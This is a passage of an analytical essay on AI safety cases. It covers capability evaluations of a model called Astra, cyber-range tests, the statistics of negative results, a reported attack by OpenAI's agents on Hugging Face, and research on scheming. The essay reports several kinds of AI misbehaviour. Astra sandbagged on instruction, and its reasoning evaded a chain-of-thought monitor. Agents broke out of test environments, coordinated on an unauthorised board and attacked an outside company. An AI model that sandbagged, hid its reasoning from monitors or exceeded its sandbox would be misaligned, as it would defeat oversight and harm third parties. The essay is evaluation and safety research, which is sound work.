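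The planted faults should also be new to the people who built the detector. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their repaired gates on 209 pieces of deliberately ruined work, and the gates accepted none. When they damaged the work in new ways and left the gates unchanged, the gates accepted 23.3% of it. A developer who has improved its monitor by testing it on one set of staged attempts should therefore measure the detection rate on another set, preferably one made by people who have never seen how the monitor works.

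## Showing that a system does or does not meet a threat definition

An application claim is a claim that a particular system or event does, or does not, fall under a threat concept. Two examples are "GPT-6 Astra has Critical cyber capability" and "the July 2026 hack was a loss of control." Settling either one requires examining the system or event as well as reading the definition, but most threat definitions describe things that no tester could responsibly let a model do.

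### From a definition to a score

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology shows how testers deal with this. OpenAI defines it as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Nobody is going to give a model to a group of novices and see whether they make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model that the company released that September, describes a substitute with four parts:

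1. An indicator, which is something that should accompany the dangerous ability. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it looks at how well the model can work out what has gone wrong in an experiment.
2. A proxy task. The model answers 322 questions about virology experiments by picking the true statements from a list. It gets credit only if it picks all of them and no false ones.
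3. A cut-off. OpenAI set it at 31%, which is roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored.
4. A judgement. An internal committee weighs all the results, including how sound the tests are, and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. It can ask for more research first.

OpenAI ran four tests of this kind on Astra:

| Test | Cut-off | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
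|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge that only practitioners have | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The result of the third test depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra declined to answer many of the questions, but a refusal does not show whether it knew the answer, and an attacker who got past the refusals would receive answers. OpenAI therefore counts every refusal as correct, which probably overstates the model's knowledge. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four cut-offs. OpenAI treats the model as High "precautionarily" and adds that studies in real laboratories might change the conclusion.

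### Errors in both directions

A model can score above the cut-off without having the dangerous ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. But on one task it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that the perfect score was partly due to memorisation, so it tested Astra on 20 flaws that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws, which suggests that it did have the skill, even though the original score was unreliable evidence of it.

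Test designers can also give answers away by accident. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. A variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name, and some interim versions of the model inferred from this that exactly one would. OpenAI has retired the test.

A capable model can also score too low, for example by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. With a cut-off of 75%, the same model would have been over the threshold on one run and under it on the other. A monitor read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of this "sandbagging". When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than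 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. A low score from Astra is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from Sol, although the experiment doesn't show that Astra has ever sandbagged without being told to.

A lack of instances causes the most difficulty in setting the cut-off. For the High threshold, OpenAI could ask virologists to sit the same test. But "Critical" biological capability includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and no group of people has a record of doing that, so there are no human scores to use as a standard. OpenAI instead uses four tests of biological prediction. It says that setting a cut-off is difficult for three of them, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

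Astra passed none of the four cut-offs, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the cut-off was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40, so it would fall short even if the experts had suggested a cut-off that was somewhat too high. On another test, the cut-off was 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528, so it would have passed if the experts had suggested 0.5.

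### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The success rate could still be about 10% after 30 failures and about 1% after 300. To show in this way that the rate was below one in a million, a developer would need about three million failures.

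A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. About a third of the time, testers who make ten attempts will wrongly report that such a model can't do the task.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their hacking ability, gave Astra seven challenges in its hardest category, and the model solved none. If we treat these as seven independent attempts at equally hard tasks, the upper bound is about 35%. (The exact formula is better here, because 3/n is a poor approximation for small n.)

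If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends on whether somebody would notice the first few attempts. If the hospital's staff lock out the gang after five tries, the gang has about a 5% chance of getting in.

The attempts must also be independent and of the right kind. Three hundred attempts at one task are a poor substitute for attempts at 300 different tasks, because a model that lacks one trick may fail every time but succeed at another hospital whose software doesn't require that trick.

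The bound applies to bad behaviour as well as to skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test OpenAI built after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If there were 30 tests, Astra's true rate in such tests could still be 10%. Even many more tests would not establish how Astra behaves elsewhere, because a model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

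### Better tools and larger budgets

The success rate p depends on the model, its prompts, its tools and how much work the testers let it do. Better tools may raise p, and then the old bound no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular raised their caps. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which a criminal could easily afford.

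AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Testers who made ten attempts with the smaller budget would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no successes, even though an attacker with 25 times the budget could succeed in 30% of attempts.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled human longer, so a low token cap cuts off the longest attacks first. AISI recommends plotting success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. The cap seems to matter most where a model can check its own work, as a hacker can by running an attack to see whether it works.

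OpenAI likewise treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound. So a negative result should come with a date and a description of the methods, as in "this model could not do it in March with the tools we had". A positive result doesn't need this caution, because a model that has genuinely done something once can do it.

### A simulated attack on a company

AISI has built a practice network called The Last Ones, in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the aim as stealing data from a protected internal database, which involves scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

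AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

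Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine total successes about 18% of the time, so these figures alone are not strong evidence that it is better. But a single success was enough to show that a model could finish.

AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gave stronger evidence of improvement. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint couldn't complete it, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The claim "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" was therefore false of the newer checkpoint, though it may have been true of the first,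 so a safety case has to specify which version of a model its claims are about.

A simulated attack harms nobody, so it is not a cyberattack on a company, but it can still demonstrate a real ability. A model that takes over a simulated network has really found the weaknesses and chained the steps together, just as a program that wins a practice game of chess has really played chess.

AISI concludes from a simulation that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. The simulation had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A hospital's security team might notice the intrusion at step 4 of the attack and cut the connection. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to later simulations.

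The result also doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone unprompted, because AISI had explicitly told it to attack. A developer can still use the model's success to show that an inability argument would fail for poorly defended networks.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber level

OpenAI defined a Critical level of hacking ability in December 2023, long before it had a model that it believed met the definition. AISI's account puts the best models of early 2024 at barely completing beginner-level cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its thresholds "speculative" and gave two conditions, either of which was enough:

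- The model can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, of every severity and "across all software projects", without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced "across all software projects" with "in many hardened real-world critical systems" in its definition of the Critical cyber threshold and left the second condition unchanged. It said at the time that it had no model at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the new version, said the threshold sounded "extremely high".

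The change of wording matters because, read literally, a model would fail the original first condition if there were even one program in the world it could not break into. Astra did not meet that condition, since it failed Irregular's hardest challenges, though it might have met the second. OpenAI changed the wording more than a year before it applied the definition to Astra, and the new wording is easier to meet. It would therefore be hard to argue that the company changed the definition to keep its model out.

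On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before from a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September it said it believed Astra met it.

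Much of the evidence for the final step came from long trials against real software. Because the definition includes the words "without human intervention", OpenAI's experts could watch for safety but could not offer the model any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and they told Astra to try that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of an operating system and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

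Irregular found that Astra could break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, and that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether the systems Astra could break into count as "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgement. A critic could accept all of these results and still deny that Astra is Critical, by reading "hardened" as "fully hardened".

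OpenAI's decision to label Astra Critical seems right to me because the definition is meant to trigger stronger safeguards. If the label is wrong, OpenAI will have slowed down some legitimate users, including people defending their own systems. Wrongly withholding it would have been worse, since OpenAI would have released without those safeguards a model that could attack browsers and operating systems.

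### What "cannot rule out" asserts

Let F(m) mean that the model m has Critical cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI could have said any of three things:

- F(m): Astra is Critical.
- ¬F(m): Astra is not Critical.
- Our evidence does not establish ¬F(m).

It said the third, which describes OpenAI's evidence and is compatible with both of the others. The third gives no probability, so a company could truthfully make that statement whether it thought the chance was 5% or 95%.

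The designation on 1 September did not show that OpenAI's statement of 7 August had been true. Even if further tests had shown that Astra fell short of Critical capability, the statement would still have been correct when OpenAI made it. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the evidence OpenAI had at the time was enough to rule out Critical capability.

A developer may be unable to rule something out simply because it has not tested for it. OpenAI's statement was informative because the company had run tests and had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. The statement also led OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

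Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show a similar pattern. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 novel ones. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Treating CB-1 as reached doesn't require proof that the model could help someone make a weapon. The CB-2 finding is negative, so it is open to all the problems with negative results described above. CB-2 also has the fewest real cases to calibrate the tests against.

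### Was the Hugging Face hack a loss of control?

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, when they were supposed to be taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

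METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. It reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This was not a loss of control as the 2025 International AI Safety Report defines it, because that definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI could have regained control by stopping the agents. It did not discover that the agents were its own until a week after the attack ended, but not knowing that it needed to stop them did not remove its ability to do so.

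The EU Code's definition is harder to apply because it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and the "or" is ambiguous. If losing any one of the three abilities is enough, the hack probably qualifies, because a developer is not reliably directing its agents when hundreds of them attack another company. But "she lost the ability to read or write" normally means that she lost both abilities. Read that way, the Code requires the loss of all three, and the hack does not qualify because OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

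Whether the hack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition, and under the Code it depends on how we read the word "or". Evidence that agents had kept running after an order to stop would make the hack look more like a loss of control, even on the stricter reading of the Code. But we can't settle which reading is correct by learning more about the agents.

A safety case can avoid the dispute by using the narrower concept of an unauthorised attack on an outside organisation. The more useful question is then what would have stopped the agents. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident. This conditional safety claim is based on a real incident, although OpenAI was testing its own safeguards.

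### Summerfield and colleagues on scheming

"Scheming" is much harder to apply because it covers a model's reasons as well as its actions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for scheming in AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim appeared to combine signs into sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, later studied the video recordings and found that Nim was often repeating signs his teachers had just made.

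Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers on scheming are making some of the same mistakes: they attribute human traits to models too readily, rely on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what scheming is. Summerfield and colleagues also want more experiments with proper control conditions.

The complaint about anecdotes is strong because researchers can run a model as often as they like. If a harmless model produces something that reads like a sinister plan once in every 1,000 runs, 5,000 runs will yield about five such transcripts. Researchers could publicize those five as evidence of a threat, so readers need to know how many runs there were.

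Control conditions matter because a model that deceives people may just be trying to follow instructions. If researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and it turns off a monitor, they should run the test again without that instruction. If the model then leaves the monitor on, obedience explains the first result better than scheming does.

In a more recent experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target while a monitor read its chain of thought. When OpenAI said nothing about the monitor, the monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that the monitor could see its chain of thought but not its actions, Astra wrote less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI takes this as evidence of a propensity to evade monitoring.

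This experiment includes the comparison that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and the difference is hard to dismiss as an anecdote. A sceptic could still object that Astra may have taken the message as a hint, since it told the model exactly what its monitor couldn't see. OpenAI could test this by telling the model only that a monitor is watching. The experiment isn't evidence that Astra has aims of its own, because OpenAI had also ordered the attack.

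Three replies to the critique seem worth taking seriously. One is that a single well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, even if it gives no evidence of how often it happens. This is right, but the case has to be one of scheming, which is usually the point in dispute.

A locked hospital database does the same damage whatever the model's reasons were, so for many safety claims the writer can describe unauthorised access without mentioning scheming. But a developer who wants to prevent a repeat still needs to know the reasons, because a misunderstanding and a hidden aim call for different remedies.

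The third reply concerns the burden of proof. Summerfield and colleagues criticise people who claim to have found scheming, but a developer writing a safety case has to support the opposite claim, that its model is not a schemer. The developer can't do that by pointing to flaws in the evidence for scheming, such as an experiment's lack of a control condition. I think this is the most important of the three replies for safety cases, and it's compatible with everything in the critique.

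The Hugging Face hack doesn't settle the question either. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked. Under the definition given earlier, a schemer also has to conceal its aim because revealing it would make it harder to achieve. The agents' use of an unauthorised message board isn't enough to show that. It would be stronger evidence if they had posted different things when they believed someone at OpenAI was reading.

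## Which threats without instances belong in a safety case

A threat that has never occurred can belong in a safety case, but a coherent definition is not enough to justify including it. Suppose somebody defines a "lethal poem" as a poem so sad that nearly everyone who reads it stops eating and dies, and asks a developer to show that its model will never write one. The definition contains no contradiction, and people could tell whether a poem had this effect. But threats like this are easy to invent, and a developer that had to address them all would have little time left for more plausible ones, such as a gang that wants to attack a hospital.

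### The charge of speculation

Some critics think that the threats AI researchers take seriously are not very different from the lethal poem. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan accuses early theorists of superintelligence of creating "a scholastic philosophy for an entity that didn't exist". He argues that they preferred thought experiments to data, and that their intricate theories had no connection with how anyone was developing AI. Researchers who study kinds of AI that nobody has built are also accused, more bluntly, of inventing the most worrying machine they can think of and then concluding that it is worrying.

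A critic can accept that "superintelligence" has a clear definition and still ask what, apart from the writer's imagination, determines which threats go into the safety case. This objection is better than the claim that a threat concept without instances is meaningless. Test results alone can't answer it, because testers have to know what they are testing for before they start.

O'Sullivan also makes the political argument that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms already happening, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers, and makes AI companies look indispensable. We can't infer how likely a threat is from the companies' motives, since smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of fire and fires still happen. But his point about attention matters for safety cases, because every threat in the case takes up time that testers could spend on another.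 He does grant that the abstract work clarified questions of control that later informed more grounded policy discussions.

### OpenAI's five tests

Developers already filter threats. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. **Plausible:** people can identify a causal pathway by which the capability leads to severe harm.
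2. **Measurable:** testers can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm would be severe by the company's definition, for example by killing thousands of people.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or they have no feasible way to remedy it.

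OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced this version in April 2025, describes risks that meet the framework's criteria as priorities to prepare for in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of it dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

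The lethal poem passes three of the tests, because its effect would be severe and irremediable, and no poem had such an effect in 2021. Inventions will usually pass these three, since whoever makes up a threat can make it as deadly, novel and irreversible as they like. Measuring the danger would be awkward, though testers could perhaps count how many readers skipped meals after reading it. The poem clearly fails on plausibility, since nobody can explain how reading a few lines would make nearly everyone ignore hunger for weeks. The plausibility test is therefore the main safeguard against arbitrary inventions.

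### Self-improvement passes and persuasion fails

One of the threats OpenAI tracks is AI self-improvement. At the Critical level, a model could carry out AI research without human help. OpenAI would recognise this level if it saw a superhuman research agent, or if, for several months, a generation's worth of model improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Nobody had seen either when the company wrote the definition.

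The pathway is plausible because models already write code and run experiments, and if they took over the rest of the research, new capabilities could arrive faster than people could check them. Developers can measure how long each generation of models takes to develop. Nobody could automate AI research with the tools of 2021, and if AI systems outgrew the methods for overseeing them, there might be no remedy. Severity is the least straightforward test because faster research doesn't directly kill anyone. The harm has to come through something else, such as a weapon that the research makes possible or a loss of human control.

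OpenAI had persuasion on its list in 2023 and removed it in 2025, explaining that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion." The blogger thezvi quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. He accepts that society has to provide part of the answer to persuasive AI, but he doesn't think this excuses the company.

Whether persuasion passes depends on how we describe it. Effective election propaganda written by a model probably fails two of the tests, because propaganda is not new and opponents have time to answer it before polling day. But OpenAI's original Critical threshold, which thezvi also quotes, was about content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such content would certainly be new and might be impossible to remedy, though the pathway to it is much less clear, since people differ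 in what persuades them and can always stop reading. At this extreme, persuasion begins to resemble the lethal poem. A developer could therefore remove a dangerous threat from its list by describing the mildest version. Describing only the most extreme version could also let a critic make a realistic threat look silly.

Persuasion reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its four categories include harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. One of the company's documents can therefore cover a risk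 that the other leaves out. OpenAI selects risks for the two documents with different purposes in mind, so a threat's absence from one doesn't show that it is unrealistic.

### Threats that nobody can measure yet

The measurability test can exclude a threat just because nobody knows how to test for it, which is not evidence that the threat is unlikely. OpenAI's "Research Categories" are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't pass all five tests. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to help someone build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI explains that people cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which limits how well it can assess that threat. A safety case that covered only the tracked categories would omit both capabilities.

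OpenAI continues to study these capabilities, and it accepts in a footnote to its framework that harms "that have never been realized" may need significant safeguards. The writer of a safety case could likewise list a threat that can't be measured, admit that no test supports a claim that the model lacks the ability, and rely on safeguards that work even if the model has it. For example, a developer that can't measure whether its model could copy itself to outside computers can still run it on machines with no outside connection.

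The plausibility test has the opposite weakness. It requires only that people can identify a pathway, so an invented one could pass. A stricter version would ask for evidence about each step, as with the attack on the hospital. Barrett and colleagues use an engineering method that encourages this. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, identify the system states that could lead to them, and model who or what is supposed to keep the system out of those states. Then they look for ways this control could fail.

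They demonstrate the method on a realistic system, a set of AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method applies to superintelligence, and that there can be no current evidence that it does. O'Sullivan would probably agree. A writer can still divide a superintelligence threat into steps, but some steps will concern a machine unlike any that people have studied, and the writer should identify those steps as the weakest part of the argument.

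### What nuclear engineers postulate

Nuclear engineers design plants to withstand accidents that may never have happened. They list "postulated initiating events", assume each one occurs, and check that the plant would survive. A classic example is a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. No commercial reactor is known to have had such a break, but American rules have required emergency cooling systems to cope with one since the 1970s.

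The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to resist. They are well trained, have explosives, and may have help from an employee. The requirement applies even if no such group is planning an attack. Guards practise against mock attackers who fit the description, so it directly affects how many guards a plant employs and where they stand.

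Three things prevent engineers from filling these lists with inventions:

- **Physics** limits what can happen. The diameter of the largest pipe sets a limit on how quickly the water can escape through a break.
- **Operating experience** shows how often pumps, valves and smaller pipes fail, even where the complete accident has never occurred.
- **Regulators** decide how unlikely an event must be before an operator may leave it out. ONR generally expects the design to cope with internal faults that would start at least once in 100,000 years, and with natural hazards as severe as would occur once in 10,000 years.

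An operator can therefore leave out a direct hit by a large meteorite without claiming that it is impossible. A list can also leave out a threat because somebody else is responsible for stopping it. When the American regulator revised its design basis threat in 2007, it excluded deliberate attacks by airliners because it considered stopping aircraft the government's job. This exclusion was reasonable only because the government had accepted that responsibility.

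AI developers have much less of each discipline. No equation predicts a model's capabilities from its training, but a few physical limits are useful. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send anything over the internet. Operating experience is short and goes out of date quickly, because developers replace their models every few months. The Hugging Face hack is now part of that experience.

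Regulation is also at an early stage. The EU's Code of Practice names risks that developers must assess, and a Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in older industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They also found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. So AI developers have no agreed limit, like the nuclear operator's once in 100,000 years, that would let them justify leaving out a threat because it is rarer.

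The design basis threat is the closer analogy for AI. Nobody can calculate how often a well-armed group will attack a power station, so officials study what real attackers have done elsewhere and decide which attacks it is reasonable to prepare for. AI developers have to make the same kind of judgement about criminals who might use a model and about the model itself.

### Who chooses the hazards?

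Feakins and colleagues argue that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI safety case should cover. Their example is goal misspecification, in which a developer trains a model towards a goal that differs from what people wanted. They ask whether this counts as a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars of damage, when deaths are foreseeable, or when the model is also superintelligent and scheming.

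Under the engineers' own definitions, a misspecified goal is a hazard in any model that has one, whether or not it has done any damage, just as the Nimrod's hot pipe was a hazard before the fire. The damage threshold instead determines what a particular safety case covers. If a model learns to flatter people because it was rewarded for their approval, the psychological harm may belong in a separate safety case from the one about mass casualties. But one of them should cover it, and Feakins and colleagues are right that some definitions of catastrophe leave such harms out.

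If the developer both chooses the hazards and writes the safety case, it can leave out hazards it has no good answer to. A nuclear operator can't easily do this, because the regulator would notice if the safety case left out a break in the largest pipe.

Their complaint about inferring safety from a lack of problems at deployment makes the choice of hazards more urgent. Tests on a finished model check for threats somebody has already listed, so finding nothing is evidence only about those threats. People who follow a project from the start can notice others. For example, Feakins and colleagues suggest that before building a new kind of model, managers consider whether its reasoning will be harder for people to read. They recommend a hazard log, a running record of the hazards a team has to deal with. With a log, people are less likely to forget a hazard between design and release, but they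 still have to decide whether to include a hypothetical one.

### When the severity is infinite

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying it by the probability then stops being useful:

0.1 × ∞ = ∞

0.000001 × ∞ = ∞

A model with a one in ten chance of ending humanity would count as no worse than a model with a one in a million chance, so a safeguard that turned the first into the second would achieve nothing. The lethal poem would also carry infinite risk if we gave it any probability above zero.

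Feakins and colleagues say a principle from British safety regulation eases the problem. Operators must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For example, a factory must fit a £500 guard to a saw that would otherwise injure someone every year, but it needn't spend £50 million to prevent one bruise in a century.

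ALARP doesn't help if the severity is infinite. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by Δp reduces the expected harm by Δp × S, where S is the severity. If S is infinite, this reduction is infinite whenever Δp is above zero, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. A developer would have to keep adding safeguards until it ran out of money, and could never say that the risk was low enough.

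But the death of everyone alive is a finite harm, of about 8 billion deaths. Counting future generations would make the number much larger, though still finite unless humanity would otherwise have lasted for ever. Suppose we are willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death. Then, before we add any margin for "grossly":

| The safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by | Expected deaths prevented | Worth spending |
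|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £16 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | £16 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | £16,000 |

ALARP now gives definite answers, but they depend almost entirely on the probability. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion for an event that has never occurred, yet the justified spending differs by nearly £16 billion between the two. Even the lethal poem would justify £16,000 of work if a safeguard lowered its probability by one in a trillion, and people can invent an unlimited number of such threats.

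So a developer can use ALARP to decide how much effort to put into reducing a risk once there is a reasonable estimate of it, but not to decide which invented threats deserve an estimate. A better reason to ignore the lethal poem is that we can invent an equally arbitrary reason to release the model. Perhaps it will write a poem so consoling that it prevents a nuclear war, but only if the developer releases the model this week. We have no more evidence for one poem than for the other, so neither should influence the decision. Evidence about the pathway to harm breaks this symmetry. We know that gangs attack hospitals and that models can find flaws in software, and we have no comparable evidence that releasing the model without safeguards would protect hospitals.

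British regulators also set an upper limit on tolerable risk. Above it, an operator normally has to reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost. ALARP applies only below the limit, so a developer couldn't use it to justify a 5% chance of catastrophe by showing that safeguards were expensive. A limit on probability also removes the need to multiply by severity. Buhl and colleagues used such a limit in their sketch, for events that kill at least 1,000 people. But under a single limit, extinction counts as no worse than a large explosion, so a writer worried about both needs a stricter limit for extinction.

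### An idle threat or a missing one

A developer can err by listing a threat that would never have materialised or by leaving out one that does. The first mistake wastes money and time. Constantin estimates that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements. These measures answered real concerns, but listing a threat that never materialises could lead to similar overhead and delays.

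Including threats that have no instances can also be dangerous. If a safety case lists 500 threats and 480 of them have no instances, such as lethal poems, the reviewers may be too tired to notice that the argument about hospitals is weak. This would be another way to produce the paper safety that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case.

Leaving out a real threat costs whatever damage it does, minus what safeguards would have failed to prevent. Studying a threat is usually much cheaper than guarding against it, so a developer doesn't have to choose between full safeguards and nothing. In another invented example, a threat would cause $100 million of damage if it is real, and safeguards costing $5 million would prevent half of that. Building them straight away makes sense only if the chance that the threat is real is above 10%:

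P × $50 million > $5 million

Now suppose a $50,000 study could tell the developer whether the threat is real. If it is, the developer builds the safeguards and comes out $45 million ahead. Where the chance is too low to justify building them straight away, the study is still worthwhile as long as:

P × $45 million > $50,000

This is true whenever P is above about 1 in 900. No study of a threat without instances will be that conclusive, so the real threshold would be higher. Still, a 2% chance that a threat is real may justify a study but not yet safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes another graduated approach, in which it reserves its strictest governance for critical capability levels but starts applying mitigations before a model reaches them. It added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026.

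Whether a threat is reversible also matters. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that this may not work for AI harms that are irreversible or global. A developer can fix a chatbot that gives bad refund advice after users complain, but nobody could use an irreversible loss of control to improve the next safety case. So it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for including an irreversible threat than for including a reversible one, provided there is some evidence of a pathway.

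People can also overlook one threat because they have rejected another. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people find a superintelligence that escapes human control implausible and mistakenly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the more basic danger is the power such a system would confer, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create. A perfectly obedient system could also confer that power. If a reviewer persuades a developer to delete "rogue superintelligence" from its safety case, the developer should check whether the case covers "obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands".

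### Threats that nobody defined

A safety case can fail even if every argument in it is sound, because its list of threats may be incomplete. In terms of probability:

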